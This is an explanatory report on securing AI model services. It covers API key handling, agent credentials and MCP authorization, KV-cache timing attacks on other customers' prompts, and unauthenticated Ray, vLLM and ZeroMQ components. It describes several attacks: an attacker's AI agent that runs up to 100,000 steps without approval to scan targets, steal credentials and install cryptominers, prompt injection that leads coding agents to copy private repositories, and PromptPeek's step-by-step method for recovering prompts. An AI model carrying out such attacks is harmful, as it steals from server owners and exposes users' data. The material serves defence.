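Attackers don't need to steal a key when the owner of a model server has left it open to anyone, and some now use AI agents to find such servers. In the summer of 2026, one agent sent its complete instructions to a decoy that the security company Symantec had set up as an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the hijacked model was meant to plan the agent's next attacks. The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, including scanning for new targets, stealing credentials and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. The server's owner would pay for the computing, and the provider of a commercial model would see the owner's account rather than the attacker's.

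Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from outside while researchers watched it. In an experiment covered in Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, the search service Shodan listed a decoy within three hours, and people began probing its capabilities an hour later. Over the following month, the decoy received 113,000 requests, of which about 23%, or roughly 870 a day, were attempts to find AI systems to exploit. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who connected their own attack software to the lab's decoys between March and May.

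Decoys record attempts, and a server that checks credentials would have rejected most of these. But given these numbers, a test server is unlikely to go unnoticed for a weekend. Model servers belong on a private network, behind a gateway that requires authentication.

### Storing, rotating and revoking keys

A provider can store a hash of each customer's API key instead of the key itself and compare hashes when a request arrives, so a thief who steals the database gets no keys they can use. Customers need the key itself to make requests, and the usual advice is to keep it out of source code and in a secrets manager, a service that stores keys encrypted, releases them only to authorized programs and records who fetched them.

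*Rotation* means replacing a key with a new one, and *revocation* means making the service refuse the old one. In a careful rotation, the operator creates a second key, installs it everywhere, checks that nothing still uses the first key, and then revokes the first. If someone skips the last step, the old key still works, and the company may not realize it.

Scheduled rotation mostly protects against leaks that nobody has noticed or dealt with. If LiteLLM had replaced and revoked its master key at least every 90 days, the leaked one would have stopped working by 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. A 90-day schedule would have been useless against Jet Night's supplier, because the whole theft took less than eight hours.

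After a key leaks, the operator should revoke it before cleaning up the file, then look for other credentials that the thief might have created or read with the key. Revoking access tokens can be harder than revoking API keys. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. A service that checks each token with the authorization server can refuse a revoked one immediately, but this requires an extra lookup for every request.

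*Secret scanning* software searches code for strings that look like credentials. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, which makes them easy to recognize, but scanners can miss keys that an operator made up without a standard prefix. Sugue lists scanning among Google's recommendations, together with restricting each key to particular models. Scanning can prevent a leak if it runs before a developer publishes code. After publication, thieves who search the same public repositories may find the key first, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. LiteLLM noticed its mistake quickly, so a better scanner would not have changed what followed.

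### Why static keys persist

Proof of possession is much safer, but most model APIs still accept a plain string, mainly because it is convenient. A developer can create an API key in a minute and use it with any programming language, and it will still work next year.

Client certificates, like server certificates, need an authority to issue them and a system to renew them on time. During the handshake, the server has to ask for a certificate before it receives any token or URL, so Campbell and colleagues expect many services to require certificates for everything at an address or to use a separate address for clients that have them.

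Short-lived tokens take more work to operate than long-lived keys. A company with 1,000 programs has to issue 24,000 tokens a day if each token lasts an hour, but it would issue 1,000 keys only once. If its authorization server fails for more than an hour, every program loses access to the API. An agent may also need a new token halfway through a long task. Each program must also prove its identity to get its first token. If it does this with a password stored in a file, a thief can copy the password and use it to request tokens. Workload identity removes the need for that password, but someone has to install and maintain it.

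Customers can't make this change alone, because the provider decides which credentials its API accepts. A company that runs its own gateway can still reduce the number of copies of its provider key. If twenty developers log in to the gateway with short-lived tokens, none of their laptops holds a provider key that a thief could resell. The gateway then needs far better protection than the ones that accepted LiteLLM's example key. A static key is a reasonable choice for a single developer with a small prepaid balance, but it is hard to justify for a cloud account that can run up $100,000 in charges in a day.

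Stronger login methods help with only part of the problem. Google recommends phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that signs only for the genuine website, so an attacker gains nothing from a fake login page. But a login normally produces a session token, and anyone who has the token can skip the login. UNC6993 ran a fake portal where visitors pasted in data containing an active token, which let the group bypass both passwords and a second login step. The GitHub token in the LiteLLM attack was also issued after the owner's two-factor login, and GitHub didn't ask for the second factor again before sensitive changes.

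### An agent that holds its user's credentials

A coding agent usually runs as its user. If the developer has logged in to GitHub and a cloud account, the agent can use both, and any service it calls will identify the caller as the developer. If a prompt injection makes the agent copy the company's private repositories to a stranger's account, GitHub still receives a valid credential from the developer's laptop.

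Proof of possession doesn't help here, even if nobody can copy the key, because the agent is allowed to ask for signatures. Fett and colleagues describe the same limit for malicious code inside a web application, which can use the key through the application. They think there is most likely no practical defence at that level except keeping the code out. Keeping malicious instructions away from an agent is difficult too, because its job involves reading text that strangers wrote.

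A better approach is to give the agent its own identity. LiteLLM's agent platform needed permission to propose code changes in certain repositories, but it held a token with the owner's power over all of them. A separate account with a narrow, short-lived token would have given the attacker much less access. It would also have let the company distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's in its records. Some tokens name both the agent and the person it is working for, so a service can apply the limits of each.

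Another option is to keep the credential away from the agent. LiteLLM's *May townhall updates* describe a design in which a gateway stores users' tokens. The agent sends its requests without a token, and the gateway adds it before contacting the outside tool. This prevents a prompt injection from making the agent reveal the token, but an injection can still make the agent send a harmful request, and the gateway will add the token to that request too.

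Attackers can also target the stored tokens. The attacker in October didn't have to trick an agent, because the platform's master key gave access to the owner's stored token. This kind of gateway is safer if it holds only tokens that have narrow permissions and expire when the task ends, and if the agent has to authenticate to the gateway too. The developer's agent might then have permission to propose changes to the billing code until six o'clock. A hostile instruction could make the agent misuse that permission before then, but the agent couldn't reach the company's other repositories.

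## Deciding what a caller may do and keeping customers apart

After a gateway has verified that a request comes from the developer's agent, it still has to determine whether to carry it out. This step is called authorization, and two principles guide most policies for it. *Least privilege* means giving each caller only the permissions its task requires. *Separation of duties* means dividing a dangerous action between two people or accounts so that neither can complete it alone. The October attack on LiteLLM used two stolen identities to get past such a division, so dividing an action helps only if stealing one identity doesn't let an attacker steal the other.

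RAND's baseline controls apply least privilege to both users and the model itself. Operators should open model interfaces only to authorized users and restrict which internal services and APIs the model can reach. Without the second restriction, an attacker might use the model to reach an internal address that is closed to outsiders. RAND also advises giving every application its own API token. If a chatbot, a nightly report and a coding agent share one token, it must carry every permission that any of them needs, and a thief who copies it from the chatbot gets all of those permissions. The controls don't set specific limits, so each operator has to choose them.

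### A policy for the coding agent

The developer's company might write the following policy and refuse everything it doesn't list:

| Rule | What the agent may do | A request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Use two approved coding models | A call to an expensive video model |
| Data | Read the billing repository and its own past conversations | Opening the HR team's stored conversations |
| Tools | Run tests and install packages from an approved list | `npm install lodosh` |
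| Network origin | Connect through the company's VPN | A valid access token sent from a rented server abroad |
| Request rate | Send 60 requests a minute | The 61st request in a minute |
| Spending | Spend $50 a day | A request that could bring the day's total to $50.40 |

The company's gateway can check the model, origin, rate and spending of every request that passes through it. It can't control which local files the agent reads or which commands the agent runs, so the laptop has to restrict both, for example with a sandbox that contains only the billing repository.

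Most of these rules have gaps. The origin rule stops a thief who has copied the access token, but not malware on the laptop. It also locks out a developer who forgot to turn on the VPN. A rate limit should count text tokens as well as requests, because one request can contain ten text tokens or 100,000. It should also cover the whole paying organization, because attackers have created new accounts to get around per-account limits.

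Data rules are harder to apply to confidential documents that a model has learned in training. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes an IBM design that keeps this knowledge in adapters, small add-ons to a shared model that are each trained on one department's documents. The gateway checks the user's role, department and clearance before sending a prompt to the model with the matching adapter. An engineer who asks for database optimization code gets examples from the company's own code, while a contractor who sends the same prompt gets general advice from the base model.

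This is safer than instructing the model to withhold a secret, because the contractor's answer comes from a model that was never trained on it. But anyone allowed to use an adapter can ask for anything in its training data, so the company has to sort its documents carefully before training. The post reports no tests of the design's security or speed.

### What a spending cap is worth

The thief who ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours made about 17 calls a second at roughly $2 each. A daily cap of $5,000 on the victim's account would have stopped the calls after

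$5,000 / (17 × $2) ≈ 147 seconds

or about two and a half minutes, and prevented more than 99% of the loss. The policy's rate limit would have helped less. At 60 calls a minute, the thief could still have spent $120 a minute, or $57,600 in eight hours.

A spending cap has to take effect automatically. Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves connected stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes. At $34 a second, a ten-minute delay costs about $20,000, whether an employee was slow to read an alert or the billing system was slow to add up the charges. A gateway can avoid the billing delay by reserving the highest possible cost of each request before forwarding it, then releasing what the request didn't use. The provider must enforce a cap too, because a thief who has a key to the provider's API can bypass the company's gateway.

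Small customers may need caps even more. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month. In February 2026, someone used their key to run up about $82,000 in 48 hours. A cap of $50 a day would have allowed about eight times their normal use and limited the loss to roughly $100. Maruccia reports that one developer told other users that platforms should automatically halt or verify charges when usage becomes abnormal.

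A spending cap can also stop legitimate work. If a company's product becomes popular, a $5,000 daily cap may shut down its chatbot on its busiest day. A thief could also shut it down by using up the day's budget with two and a half minutes of stolen calls. If each application has its own cap, a key stolen from a laptop cannot shut down the chatbot. The company can set each cap at several times the application's spending on its busiest normal day and require a second person to approve any increase.

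### Whose authority a tool call carries

When an agent asks another server to run a tool, the tool could run with the permissions of the developer, the agent or the server. Suppose the company runs a tool server that can read every repository, and an intern's agent asks it for payroll code the intern isn't allowed to read. If the server checks only its own permissions, it will return the code. This is the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its permissions for someone who lacks them. Prompt injection can create the same problem by making the agent use the developer's permissions for a stranger.

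A safer server allows only what all the relevant limits permit:

allowed = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ permissions for this task

An agent asked to explain a bug in the billing code should only be able to read that code, even if the agent's own permissions also allow editing and the developer's allow both editing and deployment.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside services. Developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The version published that month, which WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes as current in September, tightened the authorization rules. They build on OAuth, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the sequence, here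 slightly simplified:

1. The agent sends a request without an access token. The tool server refuses it and points the agent to a document that identifies its authorization server. It can also name the *scope*, or permission, that the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The agent opens the authorization server's page in the developer's browser. A field called `resource` contains the address of the tool server.
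3. The developer approves, and the agent receives a one-time code. If the response names the server that issued it, the agent checks that this is the one it chose.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, naming the same resource again.
5. The agent attaches the access token to every request. The tool server must check that it is the token's intended recipient and refuse the request if it isn't.

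An *audience-bound* access token works for only one recipient. Suppose the agent uses both a weather server and a repository server, and the weather server's operator is dishonest. The operator can copy the token the agent sends, but the repository server will reject it because it names the weather server as its recipient. The token is still a bearer credential, so someone who steals a token meant for the repository server can use it there.

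Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a tool server from passing the agent's token to another service. If the repository server needs data from a code-hosting site, it must get a separate token from that site's authorization server. The agent's token is meant for the repository server, and if the site accepted it, the site's records might not show that the repository server made the request.

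Another rule guards against a confused deputy attack in the approval step. Some tool servers use one fixed client ID at an outside service for all their users. If a user has already approved that ID, the service may skip the approval page next time. An attacker could register a program with the tool server and send the user a link, and the service might then issue a code for the attacker's program without asking the user. The tool server must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered program. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces the tightened rules to earlier failures involving token audiences and confused deputies.

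However, authorization is still optional in MCP, and the protocol's procedure for adding permissions can work against least privilege. If a token lacks a scope, the server identifies the missing one, and the agent requests a new token with that scope plus all those it requested before. An agent that first reads files, later edits them and then deploys them could end up with a token that permits all three. Starting each task with a new, minimal token avoids this.

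Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that agent identity, delegation and the authorization of individual requests remain outside the specification. If malicious text leads an agent to request a file deletion, and the agent's token includes `files:write`, the request can pass every check in the sequence. A company has to catch that request with its own policy, for example by requiring a person to approve deletions.

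### What a shared cache reveals

A policy can stop one customer from opening another's stored conversations, but customers can also learn about each other through a shared KV cache. If the first 4,750 of a prompt's 5,000 tokens match a cached prompt, the model has to process only the last 250, and the answer starts sooner. An attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and measure how soon the answer starts. The attacker doesn't need to observe the victim's traffic, so encrypting or padding the victim's connection doesn't help.

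*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 API providers for this leak in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each one token long. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measured the time to the first token. The researchers also timed completely new prompts for comparison. They collected 250 measurements of each kind and counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tries.

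They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between customers in different organizations: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization, as their documentation stated.

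A negative result didn't prove that a provider had no cache. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits, but the researchers could not detect them from response times. The method also became less accurate for prompts shorter than about 1,000 tokens, so a one-line question would have been hard to detect.

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

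The audit showed that an attacker could check a guess about a long prompt, but Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time. They could not reliably detect one more matching token, and a single mistake makes every later guess fail. Repeating a measurement doesn't solve this, because the first attempt may put the guess into the cache.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

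Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, avoided the noise in response times by observing the order in which answers came back. They presented their attack, PromptPeek, at the NDSS security conference. It targets SGLang, an open-source model server that first runs the waiting requests with the longest match in the cache. Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert", and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are":

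1. A language model on the attacker's machine suggests likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends many copies of a dummy request, "Imagine you are %", to fill the server and create a queue.
3. The attacker sends one request for each suggested word, followed by more dummies.
4. The dummies now match four tokens in the cache, because the server has already processed some of them. "Imagine you are an" also matches four, thanks to the victim's prompt, but the other guesses match only three. The server therefore answers "an" between the two groups of dummies and the wrong guesses last.

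The researchers tested PromptPeek on their own server, which ran Llama2-13B on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Counting partial recoveries, they report average success rates of 99% when the attacker knew the prompt's template, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input but not the template, and 95% with no prior knowledge. Of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts attacked without prior knowledge, PromptPeek recovered 56 completely, 102 partly and 22 not at all.

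The attack needed far fewer requests when the attacker knew the template. In one health template, 60 requests revealed the user's gender, age, weight and height. The paper's request counts leave out dummy requests, so the server probably received many more than 60. In another prompt, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

Heavy use weakens the attack. With more than 200 simulated users, new requests filled the memory and pushed out the victim's text before the attacker could recover all of it. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) addresses a related effect, in which timing attacks become less reliable when customers compete for the same server. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud, where the victim's and attacker's requests might go to different GPUs.

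ByteDance acknowledged the problem, and the researchers were discussing changes with SGLang's developers. One proposal is to move a request forward only if it matches at least three more tokens than the others. If each token has ten plausible values, an attacker would need up to 1,000 guesses for three tokens instead of 30.

### Routers that merge their customers' caches

Providers now commonly keep a separate cache for each organization, but a router can undo this separation by sending all its customers' requests with one provider credential. The provider then treats those customers as one organization.

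*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. Two accounts that called these providers directly did not share a cache, but two accounts that went through OpenRouter shared one at all three providers. On Groq, every probe for the other account's text found it in the cache, while on OpenAI only 4.8% did. OpenAI and Groq also reported the number of cached tokens in each response, so the attacker didn't need to measure response times. The sharing stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter their own provider key. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey granted access.

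Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, extended this work to five open-source gateways. None of them gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. Two test customers, Alice and Bob, sent four requests through each gateway to OpenAI:

| Request | Cached tokens with a shared credential | Cached tokens with separate provider accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a long random prompt | 0 | 0 |
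| Bob sends the same prompt | 1,408 | 0 |
| Alice repeats it | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 |

All five gateways gave the results in the middle column, and Anthropic's API showed the same pattern with slightly different numbers. Bob can tell from his result in the second row that someone else has already sent the prompt. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two of the gateways with separate provider accounts and got the results in the right-hand column.

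They also examined 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter. Customers could detect each other's prompts on 12, which accounted for 33.7% of the 28 models' traffic. The result was negative for one model and unclear for 11, and four were not tested.

In another experiment on a commercial router, Sun and colleagues recovered eight unknown words that their own second account had sent. Each word was one of four known options, giving 4^8 = 65,536 possible sequences. The experiment took 258 requests, including those that checked the result. With 2,048 options per word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests, and it also fails if the router switches servers partway through. The attack is therefore most realistic for short secrets with few possible values, such as a diagnosis in a standard form.

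Coding agents make the first step easier. Providers usually reuse cached work only when two prompts begin with the same long stretch of text, often at least 1,024 tokens. The public instructions at the start of Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode prompts are longer than that, so an attacker can copy them and then start guessing the developer's own text that follows.

A company's own gateway can have the same fault on a smaller scale. If HR and engineering share one provider key, an engineer may be able to test guesses about HR's prompts.

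### Separate caches and what they cost

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the attacks to a design choice: the server looks up cached results by the text alone. The remedy is to include the customer's identity in the lookup. In simplified form:

shared cache: lookup key = hash(text)

separate caches: lookup key = hash(customer's salt, text)

The *salt* is a value that differs for each customer, so Alice and Bob get different lookup keys for the same prompt. Bob's request can't find Alice's results, but Alice can still reuse her own. vLLM accepts a salt with each request. The gateway should compute it from the authenticated customer's identity and a secret key, because Bob could otherwise supply Alice's salt.

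Sun and colleagues tested this on one gateway connected to OpenAI. When Bob chose the same value as Alice, he found her prompt in all three trials. When the gateway replaced his value with one it had computed, he never found it. However, OpenAI provides the field involved for routing requests, not as a security control, so the company could change how it works. None of the providers in the study gave API customers a salt with a security guarantee.

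Without such a guarantee, a router's strongest option is a separate provider account for each customer, but providers limit how many it can have. OpenAI separates caches by organization and doesn't let customers buy extra organizations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows 100 per organization, so a router with one Anthropic organization and more than 100 customers has to make some of them share a workspace.

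Separate caches also cost money. Gu and colleagues expected the cost to be small because different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. That is less true of coding agents, whose users all send the same instructions. Suppose a prompt has 5,000 tokens of public instructions and 500 of private text, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. With a shared cache that already holds the instructions, each request costs as much as 1,000 normal tokens (5,000 × 0.1 + 500). With a separate cache, a customer's first request costs as much as 5,500, and later ones cost 1,000 if the cache still holds the instructions. A customer who sends one request therefore pays 5.5 times as much, but one who sends 100 pays only 4.5% more.

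Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from 3,000 real conversations and found that full separation multiplied the modelled cost by 2.29 to 3.14. Those conversations averaged fewer than two requests each, so the increase would probably be much smaller for a developer who uses an agent all day.

Sharing only the public part avoids most of this cost. The operator approves the fixed instructions in advance and applies the customer's salt from the first private token onward. In the same replay, this raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5% and exposed no private text. The protection depends on the operator never marking private text as public.

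Other designs automate the choice of what to share. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), detects sensitive text and keeps it out of the shared cache. It reduced the extra delay of full isolation by up to 40.58%, but text the detector misses can still leak. *Isonomy* (2026) is designed to isolate every request at nearly the speed of full sharing.

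A provider could also delay answers that use the cache until they are as slow as the others. The provider would still save computing time, but customers would lose the faster response. It would have to hide the cached-token count and the discount on the bill too, since either one reveals a cache match.

Customers who have to use a router can supply their own provider key, as in Fahey's tests. Starting every prompt with a long, secret random string may also protect them. Cached text has to match from the first token, so nobody else's guesses would match, though the customer would lose any savings from shared instructions. Sun and colleagues tested similar markers, about 17 to 24 tokens long, as a fallback for routers. In one set of tasks on local models, the score fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 or 85, depending on the marker. A small test on a commercial model found no such loss, so customers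 should test the string on their own tasks first.

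## Protecting the links between servers inside an AI service

The provider's gateway decrypts the developer's request before accepting it. `billing.js` then crosses several more links before the answer comes back, and the laptop's TLS connection does not protect those links.

### Why one request crosses so many links

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, so its weights take about 397 GB at one byte per parameter. An NVIDIA B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, so the weights alone need at least three GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran this model on eight in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Each GPU does part of the calculation, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token.

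Many services also run prefill and decoding on separate groups of GPUs, because computing speed limits prefill while memory speed limits decoding. *ARK* (2026) describes this as common practice and cites a DeepSeek-V3 installation on 96 GPUs. The prefill group then has to send the KV cache to the decoding group.

That cache is far larger than the text it comes from. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token:

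80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 328 KB per token

A 5,500-token prompt is about 22 KB of text, but its cache is 1.8 GB. *KVServe* (2026) explains that services also move caches to remote storage because GPU memory can't hold many long ones at once. Some systems resend the whole cache at every turn of a conversation. When llm-d ran recorded coding-agent work, about half of the cache on the decoding side arrived from prefill servers, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026).

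A KV cache can reveal the prompt, even though it looks like meaningless numbers. In the usual design, the first layer's entries depend only on each token and its position, so anyone with the model's weights can compute the entry for every possible token and see which one matches.

| What crosses the links | Typical route | What an attacker on the link could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Gateway to model servers and back | The text itself |
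| KV caches | Prefill to decoding servers; cache storage | The text, with a copy of the model |
| Intermediate results | Between GPUs that share a model | Clues to the text, or a way to corrupt the answer |
| Weights | Storage to model servers | A copy of the model |
| Control messages | Coordinator to workers | Sometimes full control of a server |
| Logs | Servers to the log store | Prompts and any credentials in them |

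### Trusting the network or checking each connection

With *perimeter security*, a firewall keeps outsiders off the internal network, and servers trust any connection from inside it. In a *zero trust* system, each server checks who is calling and what the caller may do, wherever the connection comes from. Servers can use mutual TLS and workload identity for the first check, which establishes who is calling.

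A recent attack on Ray shows why servers should check who sent a request rather than rely on where it came from. Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines and executes the jobs it receives. Developers often run a copy on their own laptops. To keep web pages from submitting jobs, Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent header, which normally identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla". But Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that header, so a page could get past the check.

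An attacker could combine this with *DNS rebinding*, in which a domain name points first to the attacker's server and then to the laptop's address, so the browser treats the two as one site. If a developer merely visited a malicious page, the attacker could run commands on the developer's laptop. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, nine months after Ray fixed it.

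These requests came from the developer's own browser, so a firewall at the edge of the network would not have blocked them. Requiring a secret token would have stopped them, because the page could not read or guess the token. Saglam recommends both isolation and authentication.

### What the software leaves open by default

Most model servers build on PyTorch, a machine learning library. Its package for running work across several machines sends messages unencrypted, has no authorization and accepts connections from anywhere. PyTorch's *Security Policy* gives performance as the reason and warns that anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. The developers intended the package for internal networks only, so they don't treat the lack of protection as a vulnerability.

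vLLM inherits these defaults, and the operator's settings may not restrict them as expected. Its `--kv-ip` option specifies a private address for KV cache transfers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that PyTorch nevertheless listened on all of the machine's network interfaces. An operator who had set the option correctly could still have exposed the service, and a malicious message to it could take over the server.

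vLLM checks the API key only for paths that start with `/v1`. Without a key, anyone who can reach the server can still use `/invocations` to run the same model or `/pause` to stop it from generating answers. The operator needs a gateway in front of the server that forwards only approved paths.

Until November 2025, open-source Ray enforced no authentication on its dashboard or API, according to Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Version 2.52 added a token check but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates the severity of that default at 9.3 out of 10. Ray turns the check on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. In 2.59, a cluster started with `ray start --head` still runs unauthenticated, with a warning, if no token exists.

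Ray's authentication token is a bearer credential that never expires, and Ray sends it in plaintext unless the operator adds encryption. Without encryption, someone who can listen on the cluster's network can copy the token and submit jobs.

### A flaw copied from one engine to another

In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. It decoded them with pickle, Python's format for turning objects into bytes and back. A pickled message can name a function for the receiver to call while rebuilding the object. Llama Stack didn't check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach its ZeroMQ port could run code on the server.

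Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes nearly identical vulnerable code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another, sometimes in whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM".

The projects chose different remedies. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to MessagePack, formats that carry data but no instructions to run. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a checksum that only holders of a shared key can compute. Oligo counts vLLM as fixed because a newer engine had replaced the vulnerable one as the default. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the old engine and told anyone still using it across several machines to keep it on a secure network. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve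 was still vulnerable.

Oligo also found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ ports open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference services, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total is not a count of vulnerable AI servers.

Encrypting those ports would have hidden the messages from eavesdroppers, but the server would still have decrypted a malicious message and run it. The remedies differ in whom they stop:

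| Change to a server that unpickles messages | A stranger who can reach the port | An attacker who controls a trusted server |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without client authentication | Can run code | Can run code |
| Mutual TLS or an HMAC | Cannot send an accepted message | Can run code |
| A data-only format | Can send false data | Can send false data |
| A data-only format with mutual TLS or an HMAC | Cannot send an accepted message | Can send false data |

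The second column matters because attackers often break into one server to reach others. In vLLM's old engine, the secondary servers connected to a primary server and unpickled what it sent. A certificate check would have exposed an impostor, but an attacker who had taken over the real primary could still have run code on every secondary. Replacing pickle with a data-only format removes that danger, but the receiver must still check the values because a well-formed message could, for example, make a worker load a different model.

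### Clusters that ran anyone's jobs

Attackers had been taking over Ray clusters for years before the browser attack. If an operator exposed Ray's Jobs API to the internet, anyone could submit a program and Ray would run it. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Some of the machines had been compromised for at least seven months, according to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials and data.

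Ray's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability, because they had designed Ray for strictly controlled networks. Instead of a patch, they published advice on safe deployment, which many users didn't follow. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand when the first campaign was discovered. Some were decoys, and the researchers had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised.

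In the second campaign, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster. Blocking outside access or requiring a token they didn't have would have stopped them. HTTPS on the Jobs API would only have encrypted their jobs in transit.

Anyone with a valid token still has access to the whole Ray cluster. Ray's *Security* page explains that Ray doesn't isolate jobs from each other or limit what each developer can do, so workloads that must stay apart need separate clusters. It also describes optional TLS for Ray's internal calls as "not a replacement for network isolation".

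### Encryption for each kind of link

| Link | Does TLS fit? | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Web-style calls (HTTP and gRPC) | Yes | Mutual TLS |
| ZeroMQ message queues | Only through a tunnel | CURVE, ZeroMQ's own encryption and authentication |
| Group communication among GPUs on different machines | Rarely | IPsec, MACsec or PSP underneath |
| Direct memory access between machines | No | IPsec, MACsec or PSP in the network card |
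| NVLink between GPUs | No | Encryption in the GPU hardware |
| PCIe between the main processor and a GPU | No | Encryption by the driver and the GPU |

Web-style calls carry prompts, answers and many control messages. These are small, so encrypting them adds little overhead. *Technical Report* (2024) cites an earlier evaluation which found that client authentication also adds very little overhead to ordinary TLS.

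Bulk transfers are harder to encrypt. One processor core in Asad and Grunseid's machine could encrypt at most about 13.9 GB per second with AES-256-GCM. A 400-gigabit network link carries 50 GB per second in each direction, so encrypting in software would keep nearly four cores busy per direction on each link.

Many AI clusters also use *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor or operating system. This cuts delays to microseconds, but *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA has no built-in encryption. TLS normally encrypts data in software before it reaches the network card, and RDMA skips that step. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) warns that RDMA also bypasses the operating system's access controls. An attacker on the network may be able to insert packets that write to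 another machine's memory.

Network cards can encrypt traffic between servers. IPsec encrypts packets between two machines, whichever switches they pass through. MACsec protects one cable at a time, so a switch between two MACsec links decrypts the data, and anyone who controls that switch can read it. PSP, a protocol from Google, can give each connection its own key and suits hardware that handles a very large number of connections. All three add a few dozen bytes to a packet, or around 1% for a 4,096-byte payload. This overhead is often a smaller burden than the price of cards and switches that can encrypt at full speed.

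IPsec has a further weakness when two customers share a network card. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that one customer could insert packets into the other's RDMA connection even with IPsec on. Both customers' traffic followed the same IPsec rules, so the receiving card couldn't distinguish between them. The paper proposes a four-byte header that identifies the sending connection. According to *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024), another design, sRDMA, adds a keyed checksum to each packet's header.

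GPUs that share a model or train one together use *collective* operations, in which every GPU contributes data to a joint result. In an *all-reduce*, each GPU starts with its own numbers and ends with the sum across all GPUs. A common method arranges n GPUs in a ring and passes pieces of the data around it in 2(n − 1) steps, so four GPUs need six steps and eight need 14. With encryption on, each GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at every step.

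How much encryption slows training depends heavily on how software batches the exchanges between GPUs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured training on four GPUs with encrypted exchanges. Each training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger batches cut the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of only 11% to 13% on eight B200 GPUs when training in a standard 16-bit number format. The two studies trained different models in different ways, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much newer hardware helps.

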